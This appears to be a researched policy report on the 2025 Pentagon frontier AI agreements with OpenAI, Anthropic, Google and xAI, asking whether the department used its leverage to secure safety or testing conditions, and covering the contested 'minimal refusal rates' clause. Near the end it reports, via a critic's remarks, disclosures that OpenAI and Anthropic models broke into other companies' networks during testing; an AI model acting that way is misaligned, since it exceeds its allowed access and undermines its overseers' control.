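# The 2025 Pentagon frontier AI contracts as a test of defense buyer leverage

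## What did the Pentagon buy in 2025, and under what kind of agreement?

In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense signed agreements with four AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each allowed the department to pay up to $200 million for prototypes built on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed for the government. The public saw little of the terms until September 2026, after a freedom-of-information lawsuit had produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) covers those papers.

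The awards are a test of buyer leverage, which is a buyer's ability to obtain terms that a seller accepts only because refusing would be worse for it. A government might use leverage to obtain a safety condition, a term that requires the vendor to meet a safety, testing or reliability standard before it can be paid, deploy its product or win a renewal. The department is a very large buyer with contracting powers that ordinary customers lack, and in 2025 it used those powers to deal directly with the leading developers. If size and special authority can secure a safety condition from an AI company, these agreements are a likely place to find one.

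The administration has called the Department of Defense the Department of War since September 2025, so writing from 2026 often uses the new name for earlier events. For example, the law firm Goodwin (2026) refers to the "US Department of War" in its account of Anthropic's July 2025 award.

### The four awards

The Department of Defense announced the first agreement, with OpenAI Public Sector LLC, in its daily contract list, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). OpenAI was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". "Enterprise" here covers the department's administration and business systems. OpenAI (2025) launched a government sales initiative, OpenAI for Government, on the same day.

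Four weeks later, on 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to all four companies, including OpenAI, to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". A CDAO official had used a similar phrase in June in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*, where the reporter explained it as semi-autonomous software agents that take over mundane tasks from people.

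The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, of San Francisco. The CDAO's announcement lists xAI instead of AIQ Phase, with the same date and value, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI signed. The department described all three companies' work in the same sentence, including the error "in across warfighting and enterprise domains," so the notices do not show what each company was going to build.

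The companies gave a little more detail. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that OpenAI mentioned cyber defense, health care for service members and their families, and the analysis of acquisition data. Google offered AI agents, chips for training models, and access to its data centers, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. xAI launched Grok for Government on the day of the award, and Anthropic had introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for defense customers, the month before.

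The department created the CDAO, the office that signed the agreements, in 2022 by merging several existing AI efforts. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that senior posts there were vacant and that there were rumors of cuts. The CDAO describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI "from the boardroom to the battlefield". That mission gives it some reason to avoid terms that would slow a purchase, whatever its bargaining position.

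After an agreement is signed, a model still has to be put on a military network, and how widely it can be used depends on the impact level of the cloud system that hosts it. The department assigns these levels according to how sensitive the system's data are. Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers data classified up to secret. xAI has written that its government platform, once generally available at level 5, could enter the daily work of all 3 million military and civilian employees. The impact level reflects the security of the hosting system, so a system can earn one regardless of how good the model's answers are.

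Checking the answers is part of test and evaluation, the department's formal process for establishing that a system works, is safe and suits its intended use. The phrase also appears in the award notices, which say that all four awards drew on "research, development, test and evaluation" funds. That is a budget category, and being paid from it does not oblige a company to test anything.

### The ceiling and the money committed

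Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, the most the department may pay under it. At signing, the department had obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each company. The four obligations total just under $8 million, about 1 percent of the combined $800 million ceiling.

Some of the press mistook the contract ceilings for planned spending. Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon was "going to spend almost $1 billion". The vendors were more careful. Anthropic described an agreement "with a $200 million ceiling", and Kelly (2025), the Google vice president who announced the company's award, called it a "$200 million-ceiling contract".

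The best public source on what happened after signing is a set of records kept by HigherGov, a contract-data service. The records cover OpenAI (*HQ08832590012*), Google (*HQ08832590013*), Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*).

| Company in the notice | Date of notice | Obligated at signing | Latest recorded total | Recorded end date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (March 2026) | 15 June 2027 |
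| Anthropic PBC | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) | 14 July 2027 |
| Google Public Sector LLC | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) | 14 July 2027 |
| AIQ Phase LLC (xAI) | 14 July 2025 | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 2025) | 14 July 2027 |

The department estimated in its notices that all the work would finish in July 2026, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. HigherGov already listed two-year terms for Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase in August 2025, which matches Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end in June 2026, and the parties later extended it by a year.

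The OpenAI record is the most informative about funding because it was last changed on 31 March 2026, nine months into the agreement. By then, the potential value had risen by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The total obligated was still $2.0 million, although OpenAI and the department had signed an amendment on 27 February that took the work onto classified networks. The amendment may have added no money, or the money may run through another contract that HigherGov does not link to this agreement. The records for the other three companies are too old to show whether the department has added funds since August 2025.

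Breaking Defense had taken a more favorable view of the OpenAI award in June 2025. Its reporter contrasted the deal's quick completion date with big Pentagon technology contracts that advertise a huge total, run for many years and guarantee only a small fraction of the money. The record as of March 2026 gives that contrast little support, because the end date had slipped by a year and 99 percent of the ceiling was still uncommitted.

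The department can release or withhold the uncommitted 99 percent as it likes, which in principle gives it leverage over vendors. That leverage may be limited, because even the full $200 million was only 2 percent of the annual revenue OpenAI claimed at the time.

### How an other transaction agreement works

The department called each award a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". An other transaction (OT) agreement is a binding contract that is exempt from most standard federal procurement rules. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*, reporting on Anthropic's award, described OT agreements as a flexible way to fund research and prototypes.

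Section 4022 of Title 10 of the US Code lists who may use the prototype version. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, they are the directors of two defense research and innovation agencies, the secretaries of the military departments, and other officials whom the Secretary of Defense designates. The CDAO said it had used its "organic acquisition authority" for the 2025 awards, which means that it made the purchases itself instead of asking another office to make them.

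The project must also qualify, though the requirements are easy to meet. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022* summarizes a "prototype project" as work such as a proof of concept, a pilot, a demonstration or agile development, which would cover most early uses of a language model. One way to qualify is to have a "nontraditional defense contractor", a firm that does not usually do defense work, play a significant part. HigherGov lists all four agreements under that heading, including Google's, and reports no outside funding for any.

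OT agreements are exempt mainly from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government-wide rulebook for how agencies compete, price and word their contracts. HigherGov lists the four agreements as exempt from the cost accounting standards, which prescribe how a contractor must track its costs, and as not needing a subcontracting plan. A standard contract comes with many clauses already in it, while the parties to an OT agreement negotiate far more of the text. A testing requirement is therefore included only if one of them asks for it, though few rules prevent them from asking.

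OT agreements also appeal to sellers. For the doctoral thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They saw the department as an attractive customer despite its traditional procurement rules, and they favored contracts that are flexible, negotiated and prompt. Bowne concluded that the department should rely on OT agreements to attract such firms. The implications for leverage are mixed. Firms that want the business anyway might accept a safety condition in exchange for lighter paperwork, but a department that chooses the lighter form to attract them has conceded something before talks begin. Bowne's respondents came from firms of all sizes, and the thesis predates the 2025 awards by two years, so it is weak evidence of how these four companies saw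 the matter.

The department itself decides whether a prototype has succeeded. An older printing of the law at Justia allows a production award "when the Department determines" that an individual prototype is successfully completed. The section sets no technical standard for success, on safety or anything else, so the standard has to come from the agreement or from the officials who assess the result. This makes the definition of success a natural place for a safety condition. For example, the parties could agree that a prototype counts as complete only once it has passed a given reliability test.

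That judgment matters because success can allow the department to give the same company a follow-on production contract without inviting other bids. The law permits this only if the department used competitive procedures to choose the company for the prototype and the company completed the prototype successfully. The follow-on contract can cover producing or sustaining what the prototype demonstrated.

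The list that announced OpenAI's award also includes a contract the Navy gave Booz Allen Hamilton the same day, worth up to $96 million, to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy took no other bids, citing the exception for production work that follows an other transaction (OT) prototype.

A follow-on production contract of more than $100 million requires a senior official to determine in writing that the conditions were met and that using the authority is "essential to meet critical national security objectives", according to the 2023 text of the law at GovInfo. The official must also notify the defense committees of Congress. Both duties were still in the law in March 2026, according to the copy at CustomsMobile. Neither requires a separate finding about safety, so the product's reliability comes up only as part of the earlier judgment that the prototype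 succeeded.

The xAI award may be open to challenge under the competition requirement. HigherGov lists all four prototype awards as competed, but *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, from Sen. Warren's office, cites reports that xAI was a "late-in-the-game addition" that nobody had considered for such contracts before March 2025. If those reports are right, a rival could question whether the department truly competed the xAI prototype, and therefore whether it can award xAI production work without bids.

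### Prototype agreements or task orders?

Some coverage described a different arrangement. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported that the four companies "will compete for task orders under a new DOD vehicle". That describes a multiple-vendor indefinite-quantity contract, in which the government signs up several vendors, sets a maximum, leaves the quantity open and has the vendors bid for each order as needs arise. The same article also called the awards "individual contracts", which is hard to reconcile with a shared vehicle.

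The department's notices show that the AI companies received OT agreements. In its list for 14 July, the department labeled many contracts "indefinite-delivery/indefinite-quantity" and wrote that two refinishing firms "will compete for each order". It used no such language for the AI companies, each of which got a separate agreement with its own sum and number. The agreement numbers have a 9 where those of indefinite-quantity contracts typically have a D. Anthropic called its award an OT agreement, and the papers released in 2026 consist of prototype agreements and amendments to them.

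The type of agreement affects where the department could apply pressure. With task orders, it could have made the four companies compete for every job and given the work to whichever model tested best. Under separate agreements, it can still take its business to a rival, but it bargains with one company at a time, at signing, at each amendment, and when it decides whether to move to production. With OpenAI, these chances to bargain came quickly. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the two sides were signing a version of the agreement numbered P00003.

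## What did the department's responsible-AI principles ask of vendors?

Officials negotiating the 2025 awards had plenty of material to draw on if they wanted a safety condition. The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel. Over the next five years it published guidelines, worksheets and toolkits for applying them. The department does not develop or deploy AI that conflicts with the principles, according to the CDAO's undated web page *Responsible AI*. Taken literally, that policy covers every model in the 2025 agreements.

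### The five principles

The wording in the table comes from *A Closer Look*, published by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was the department's AI office until it became part of the CDAO. The principles apply to both combat and non-combat work. They do not mention suppliers, so the right-hand column is an interpretation of what each principle would require of a company that sells a language model.

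| Principle | The department's wording | What it would mean for a language model supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible | "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use | Tell users about the model's known weaknesses, so that they can judge when to rely on it |
| Equitable | "The Department will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities" | Supply the results of bias tests, for example on whether the model rates similar personnel files differently by sex or race |
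| Traceable | Staff will have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", with "transparent and auditable" methods and data sources | Disclose something about training data and methods, which AI developers usually guard closely |
| Reliable | AI will have "explicit, well-defined uses", with "testing and assurance within those defined uses across their entire life-cycles" | Agree on a list of uses, test the model in each, and test again whenever the model changes |
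| Governable | The department will be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" | Provide activity logs, and a way to switch the model off or go back to an earlier version |

All five principles describe what the department, its staff or its systems will do. They require something of a vendor only where the department cannot meet them alone. Officials can exercise judgment and care on their own, but they need the vendor's cooperation to audit the data sources of a model it trained in private, and may need it even to learn that the model has changed. The department may need leverage to get that cooperation.

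The "reliable" principle comes closest to a safety condition. Suppose the department wants a model for a defined use, such as flagging aircraft maintenance reports that describe a dangerous fault. Evaluators could test the model on 300 such reports and count how many it misses. They would also need to include some harmless reports to check that it doesn't flag everything. If it misses none of the 300, the evaluators can be about 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than 1 percent of similar reports. The agreement could make that result a condition of payment. It could also require the vendor to repeat the test after every update, which would cover the "entire life-cycles" part of the principle.

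A good score on maintenance reports would be no evidence that the same model can summarize intelligence, which would need its own test. This makes the reliable principle awkward to apply to a purchase of general-purpose models, because someone must first list the uses. The White House (2024) expected in its October 2024 national security memorandum on AI that shared, multi-purpose systems might take over many jobs that agencies had given to separate, specially built tools. The 2025 award notices went further, since "warfighting and enterprise domains" covers almost everything the department does.

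### From principles to worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit, an office that brings commercial technology into the military, made an early attempt to turn the principles into questions for vendors. In November 2021 it released its Responsible AI Guidelines for use in its own prototype and purchasing programs (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*). The guidelines include one worksheet each for a project's planning, development and deployment. The worksheets covered, among other things, how the vendor would prevent manipulation of the model and how it would evaluate the system's performance (Toh and Ayoub 2026, *The Business of Military AI*, Brennan Center).

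In June 2022, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a department-wide plan for applying the principles. It outlines more than 60 lines of effort, according to the CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), which announced the toolkit as one of the pathway's main products. The toolkit takes a project team through a series of assessments over the life of an AI system, a process the CDAO called "voluntary". In the toolkit's guide to risk, the CDAO adds that the questions are not "go/no-go criteria" and do not amount to an authority to operate, the approval a system needs to run on a military network. The toolkit therefore did not bar a project manager from fielding a system after recording a serious weakness in it.

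In August 2023 the deputy secretary set up Task Force Lima, a group inside the CDAO, to work out how the department should use generative AI. The CDAO published the group's conclusions in December 2024 in its *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), which listed limited testing techniques, hallucinations and security vulnerabilities among the technology's main technical problems. The task force said leaders should deploy generative AI only where it was well suited to the job. It also recommended placing test and evaluation teams inside pilot projects and making sure the department could license frontier models.

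The 2025 awards gave the department a direct route to frontier models. The task force found that traditional procurement, designed around hardware, significantly hindered continuous testing of generative AI. OT agreements avoid most traditional procurement rules, so if the task force was right, the awards should also have made it easier to build testing into the pilots.

In the same month, the CDAO released a generative AI version of the toolkit to help project leaders apply an earlier department memorandum on guidelines and guardrails for the technology. This version added 33 tools and a screening guide for deciding whether generative AI was the right choice, according to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The CDAO described the memorandum as guidance to parts of the department and the toolkit as a technical resource, and by that description neither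 placed a duty on vendors.

Toh and Ayoub note that the principles have no legal force of their own, but that the department can make them requirements in directives or contracts. A directive binds the department's own staff and affects vendors indirectly, through the evidence that officials must collect before approving a system. The department has had such a directive for autonomous weapons since 2012, and the current version requires senior officials to review these weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not cover a chatbot that drafts reports. A contract clause is more direct, because the vendor has agreed to it and the department can tie payment to it.

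### How 11 vendors responded

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* is the best evidence of what happens when the department puts these questions to companies. Eleven technology vendors tried the guidelines in 2022 on prototypes they were building for the unit. The setting was similar to that of the 2025 awards because the unit relies heavily on OT agreements. It awarded more than 500 between 2017 and early 2025, by Toh and Ayoub's account. But the unit was reviewing its own process, it published few numbers, and the work took place before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

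In some cases, the vendors' first answers were too short for the unit to judge whether a project complied. Toh and Ayoub put the finding more strongly, writing that contractors tend to leave out sensitive information or even basic details about how their algorithms work. In its own account, the unit reports that some vendors worried about trade secrets, but it describes only one that was reluctant to answer a particular question, about how it checked for unintended bias. The unit settled the vendors' concerns by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted a description of the vendor's metrics, not its source code.

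Unclear instructions may explain some of the short answers. The unit recommended telling vendors at the start how much detail to give. It estimated that a worksheet would take roughly two to six hours at each stage, and longer for riskier projects, which comes to 6 to 18 hours over three stages. That is a trivial amount of work for a company with one of the 2025 awards, so the department would not have needed much leverage to ask for it, though running the tests would take more work.

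Several companies were unsure whether the guidelines were law, and their lawyers discussed the question with the unit more than once. The unit answered that the guidelines were program recommendations, although a contract could require a company to follow them. A vendor would usually show that it had followed them by getting the unit to accept a completed worksheet.

The unit counted the process as successful if it had identified and documented problems, whether or not anyone had solved them. This was sensible because a vendor that expects a penalty for admitting a flaw is likely to hide it. But a company could fill in every worksheet honestly and still deliver an unreliable product. A safety condition would also have to set a minimum level of performance for the product.

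The department's own lack of capacity was a bigger problem than the vendors' reticence. The unit found that the department often lacked suitable staff or tools to monitor vendors' performance after deployment, and depended on the vendors to monitor themselves. The offices that bought the systems rarely budgeted for monitoring, and as far as the unit knew, nobody in the defense enterprise had yet audited a deployed AI system. This weakens any promise of testing over a system's whole life cycle, because even if the department writes repeat tests into an agreement, it must rely on the vendor's account when it cannot run the tests or check the results.

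Vendors were also slow to share how they maintained and updated their models unless the government specifically required it. The unit recommended asking about responsible AI in the request for proposals, so that companies with better plans had an advantage in the selection, and then writing the work into the first statement of work, with costs and deadlines. This is good advice for a buyer that wants leverage, because a company still competing for an award has more reason to agree than one that already has it. The unit also saw a correlation between a firm's grasp of responsible AI and its overall performance. With 11 vendors and no published figures, that is only suggestive, but it gives a buyer a self-interested reason to ask.

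### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, known as NSM-25, came closer to binding rules. The detailed requirements were in the White House's accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited a few uses of AI and classed others as "high-impact". Toh and Ayoub's examples of high-impact uses include classifying a person as a terrorist and tracking people for military action by their biometric markers alone.

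Agencies had to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, lists these practices as assessing risk and impact, testing the system sufficiently in a realistic context, training and assessing its operators, and ensuring appropriate human oversight of decisions. Agencies also had to list their high-impact uses every year.

The framework did require testing, but probably for only part of what the four companies were offering. It covered AI in national security systems, a legal category that excludes most routine business software. Helping to identify terrorism suspects would have required testing, but analyzing acquisition data, one of the uses OpenAI mentioned, probably would not have.

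The duty also lay with the agency. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the framework as applying primarily to the government and not to the private sector. A vendor could therefore sell the department a model that nobody had tested in realistic conditions, and the department would have to test it before any high-impact use. To do that well, officials might need technical documentation, special access or help from the vendor's engineers. The framework gave them a reason to ask for this support, but they would have to secure it in the agreement.

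An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a minimum practice if following it would do exceptionally grave damage to national security, increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A waiver lasted one year, and the officer could renew it indefinitely. In the department, that officer would presumably have been the head of the CDAO, the office that signed the 2025 agreements, so the same office could buy a model and waive the requirement to test it.

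Toh and Ayoub object that the wording about critical operations is open-ended, which seems right. They also find it unclear how practices meant to reduce risks to privacy or safety could increase them. That objection is weaker, because a realistic test may require real people's records, and collecting them creates a privacy risk.

Outsiders had little chance of seeing how the department used this discretion. Toh and Ayoub point out that agencies did not have to give Congress their inventories of high-impact uses, and that no independent body checked whether agencies followed the rules.

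### What still applied when the department signed

By the summer of 2025, the Trump administration was dismantling Biden's AI policy. In January, Trump had ordered senior officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). He had also rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had led to the national security memorandum.

The memorandum itself remained in effect until June 2026, when a new presidential memorandum replaced it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026 that the administration was still considering how to update it. The framework's testing duties therefore still applied, at least formally, when the department signed the four agreements. Officials had good reason to expect the rules to change, which may have made them less inclined to build new contracts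 around them.

The five principles appear to have remained in place too. They date from Trump's first term, so an order aimed at Biden's measures did not clearly apply to them, and the department did not redefine "responsible AI" until January 2026. The department's original announcement, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be out of date, but the notice concerns the web page and does not revoke the policy. The status of the 2022 pathway and the toolkits, which date from the Biden years, is less certain. This matters little for the toolkits, since project teams were free to ignore them anyway.

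The Defense Innovation Unit took its guidelines off its website sometime in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not establish whether anyone still follows them. The removal probably made no difference to the four awards, because the guidelines were for the unit's own projects and the CDAO handled these purchases itself. The CDAO could have used the unit's worksheets but was not required to.

The CDAO was also working without finished guidance on how to buy AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the department had no department-wide guidance and no timeline for producing any. GAO recommended that the CDAO make it a priority, and the department agreed, but the recommendation was still open in May 2025. The CDAO had drafted a decision aid, which was under internal review, and was planning guidelines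 for generative AI and a steering group on contracting practices. The department announced its agreement with OpenAI the following month.

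## What safety, testing or reliability terms do the released contracts contain?

The text of the four agreements published so far contains no clear safety condition and sets no level of safety or reliability that a model had to reach. The companies had to advise the department on AI risks, take part in exercises and build prototypes, and OpenAI may have had to test some of its models. The government has blacked out much of the text, though, so those passages could contain a safety condition.

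The Intercept obtained the documents through a lawsuit, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that works through the US courts to reduce risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. The nonprofit hosts them on its website. They include paperwork from the original deals with all four companies, later amendments, and one contract for using OpenAI's models on classified networks.

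The Intercept's two articles quote only a small part of the 400-plus pages, and they favor striking passages over routine ones, such as those on how the department accepts a delivery. The Intercept has also been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, which is relevant because OpenAI disputes the status of the most controversial document.

### Telling a safety condition from other terms

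A contract term can mention risk or responsibility without obliging the vendor to deliver a safe product. A term is a safety condition if it entitles the department to refuse to pay, deploy or renew when the vendor's model proves unreliable. If the vendor can meet the term even with an unreliable model, the department has bought an advisory service.

The department also makes some assessments itself, such as reviewing a system's security before allowing it onto a military network. Such a review can be strict, but the vendor has promised nothing about the result, and officials can relax the standard without asking anyone outside the department.

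The table applies this check to the known terms.

| Term | Company | Kind | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding uses for AI | OpenAI and Anthropic, by their own accounts | Advisory service | A company can suggest a use without showing that its model is reliable at it |
| Briefings and feedback on strategy | All four | Advisory service | A briefing on poor results would still count as a briefing |
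| Tabletop exercises | All four | Advisory service | The company's duty is to take part |
| Seminars on "responsible AI" | Google | Advisory service | The company's duty is to teach |
| Risk forecasting and threat ideation | All four | Advisory service | A forecast of serious danger would fulfill the term |
| Judging whether a prototype succeeded | All four | Department assessment | The law leaves the decision to the department |
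| Security approval for military networks | All four | Department assessment | The department sets and applies the standard |
| Testing and refining national security models | OpenAI | Possible safety condition | Testing was a deliverable, but there is no published pass mark and the parties call the text a draft |
| Engineers working inside the military | OpenAI | Advisory service | They help staff install and use the product |
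| "System Oversight" | OpenAI | Unknown | The government has withheld the whole section |

### What the companies agreed to do

Much of the work was to help the department decide what to use AI for. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it would help "identify and prototype" ways of improving the department's administration. Anthropic announced a month later that it would work with the department to find where frontier AI could have the most effect. This advice could help evaluators, who need a defined use before they can choose test cases. But none of the published text requires a suggested use to be tested.

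All four agreements have a two-way "information sharing" provision. According to The Intercept, the companies agreed to provide access to their best language models, comment on the department's plans for adopting AI, and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. The briefings could provide some of the understanding that the department's "traceable" principle calls for, but the quoted wording does not mention training data or methods, which an auditor would most want to see.

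In return, the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, the department's plans for AI, and "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases". A benchmark dataset is a collection of test questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers. Developers can use one to improve a model for military work, but if they train the model on the questions, even by accident, its score will overstate how well it handles new ones. The department could guard against this by sharing only some of the questions and keeping the rest secret for its own tests. Whether it held any back is not public.

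Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were also due to join the department in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a simulated event. For example, officers might have to act on an AI-written summary that omits an important warning, to test whether they notice. Such an exercise could teach the department a lot about how its staff would misuse or over-trust a model, but it would put no pressure on the company to fix the model.

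Google's seminars are a harder case because they cover the responsible deployment of AI. They could meaningfully improve safety, since the department's first principle relies on its staff to exercise judgment and Google's engineers know the weaknesses of its models better than most officers do. But Google would complete the task by holding the seminars, even if its model later failed in the field. And a vendor that teaches responsible use has a reason to favor practices that involve using more of its product. Google was also to brief the department on adversaries' AI tactics, in classified and unclassified settings.

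Each agreement mainly called for a set of prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four also anticipated "iterative refinement" of models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A prototype could serve these broad purposes on average while sometimes failing badly. For example, a tool that halves the time needed to write intelligence summaries has military utility even if one summary in a hundred is dangerously wrong.

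Refinement also creates a need for more testing. Calibre Defence reported that Anthropic would fine-tune its prototypes on the department's data. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. This changes how the model behaves, so test results from the original version may no longer apply. New tests would then be needed under the department's "reliable" principle, but the published passages do not require the companies to run or pay for them.

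The Intercept's articles do not quote the agreements' criteria for a successful prototype, where a safety condition would fit most naturally. One common way to judge success is to ask users whether the prototype works for them, which is a good test of usefulness but a poor test of safety.

Suppose 50 analysts each use a summarizing tool 20 times, and it omits a crucial fact 1 percent of the time. That makes 10 bad summaries out of 1,000, so most of the analysts will never receive one. Those who do will notice only if they read the original documents, which the tool is meant to spare them. All 50 could therefore honestly approve the prototype. If the department relied on user approval alone, it would need a separate test to find the errors.

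A contract could require the vendor to get its platform approved for deployment at impact level 5. That would bind the vendor, but only on data security. Level 5 would also be too low for some of the work the press expected. Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* described prototypes that would read classified data and make recommendations inside existing military software.

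Three of the four companies have since reached a wide group of users. On 31 August 2026, the department announced that it was adding ChatGPT and Grok to its general-purpose AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### OpenAI's conditions on its customer

Of the conditions the companies announced in 2025, the clearest applied to the department. OpenAI wrote in its June statement, "All use cases must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines." This is a usage restriction, a vendor's limit on what customers may do with its model. It may prevent some dangerous uses, but it doesn't make the model reliable in the permitted ones. Using a model to summarize health care rules for military families would comply with OpenAI's policies, but the model could still get the rules wrong.

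A vendor can also rewrite its own policies. OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" use until 2024, as The Intercept points out. If the 2025 agreement referred to whatever policies OpenAI had in force at any given time, the company could have loosened or tightened its restrictions without negotiating an amendment. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the agreement fixed a particular version. It also did not mention any test that its models had to pass, though it would have had good reason to if it wanted to reassure the public.

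### Vendors as forecasters of risk

The agreements also called for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Threat ideation means thinking up ways someone or something could cause harm. This is the advisory work most closely related to safety, and it has attracted the most criticism.

The contracts cite the companies' expertise as the reason for the task. According to the passage quoted by The Intercept, frontier AI labs have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of developments, so they can help the department understand the risks of upcoming models "to avoid strategic surprise and to mitigate the associated risks". In its July 2025 announcement, the CDAO similarly credited frontier AI companies with pioneering efforts to address the technology's risks as well as its benefits.

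There is a good case for this because developers work with new models before their customers do, sometimes long before. If a company warned in March that a model due in June was unusually good at finding software flaws, the department would have three months to repair its systems. An independent evaluator could give the same warning only if the developer granted it early access to the model.

The forecasting exercises probably covered both the dangers of the companies' own products and adversaries' uses of AI, though this is unclear. The Intercept describes the exercises as predictions of the dangers that the companies' own products might pose. The quoted passage is broader, since it covers future "frontier AI models or features" in general, and "strategic surprise" usually means being caught unprepared by an adversary. Calibre Defence reported that Anthropic would use its forecasting skills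 to help anticipate adversarial uses of AI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the arrangement was "a very concerning development". She argued that the labs had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and had emphasized risks that suited them, such as an AI arms race and speculative threats to human existence. She said companies that report on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and independent assessments would serve the public better. She also questioned whether the labs were fit to help build guardrails, given recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

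Vendors have a conflict of interest that could distort the forecasts in two ways. A vendor hoping for the uncommitted 99 percent of its contract ceiling has a reason to understate the flaws in its current product. It also has a reason to exaggerate what adversaries might do with AI, because the department might respond by buying more AI. Officials should therefore be most skeptical when a company reports that its own model is safe or that a rival power is advancing quickly.

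The break-ins are more ambiguous evidence. They show that two leading developers failed to control their models during tests, which should lower confidence in their foresight. But the companies disclosed the break-ins publicly, and the department would want this kind of information from a vendor. An arrangement that gave officials such reports early and let independent evaluators check them would address much of Khlaaf's objection.

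She also objected to AI labs taking over decisions about how much danger is acceptable in matters of life and death, which she called a "subversion of democratic processes." *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the argument at greater length. The paper describes how risk analysts during the Cold War set thresholds, or maximum tolerable levels of risk, for nuclear systems. Those thresholds still influence how experts evaluate defense and safety-critical systems. The paper argues that governments have agreed on no such thresholds for AI, and that industry labs and AI safety organizations have set their own instead.

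The published contract text calls for the companies to forecast their models' errors, but it contains no safety condition, which would have set a threshold for acceptable error. A company might forecast that its model will make a serious error in one of every 500 summaries. Someone then has to decide whether that rate is tolerable in reports on spare parts, and whether it is tolerable in reports used to choose targets. The text does not give the companies that decision, but if the department has set no threshold of its own, officials may end up adopting the vendor's view of what is acceptable.

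### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. Two of the released documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI for models that would refuse as few requests as possible. OpenAI and the department both deny that the final agreement contained this language.

The Intercept found the wording in P00003, an amended version of the agreement. One deliverable required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The text defined Mission Models as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify the problem sets or which requests the models should stop refusing.

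OpenAI and the government signed a separate form on 6 February 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the refusal clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

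Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but he was unsure what it was or why the government had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days afterward, the Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document "was not the final version" and that the department would provide the correct one, but gave no definite date. No corrected version appears to have become public by early December 2026.

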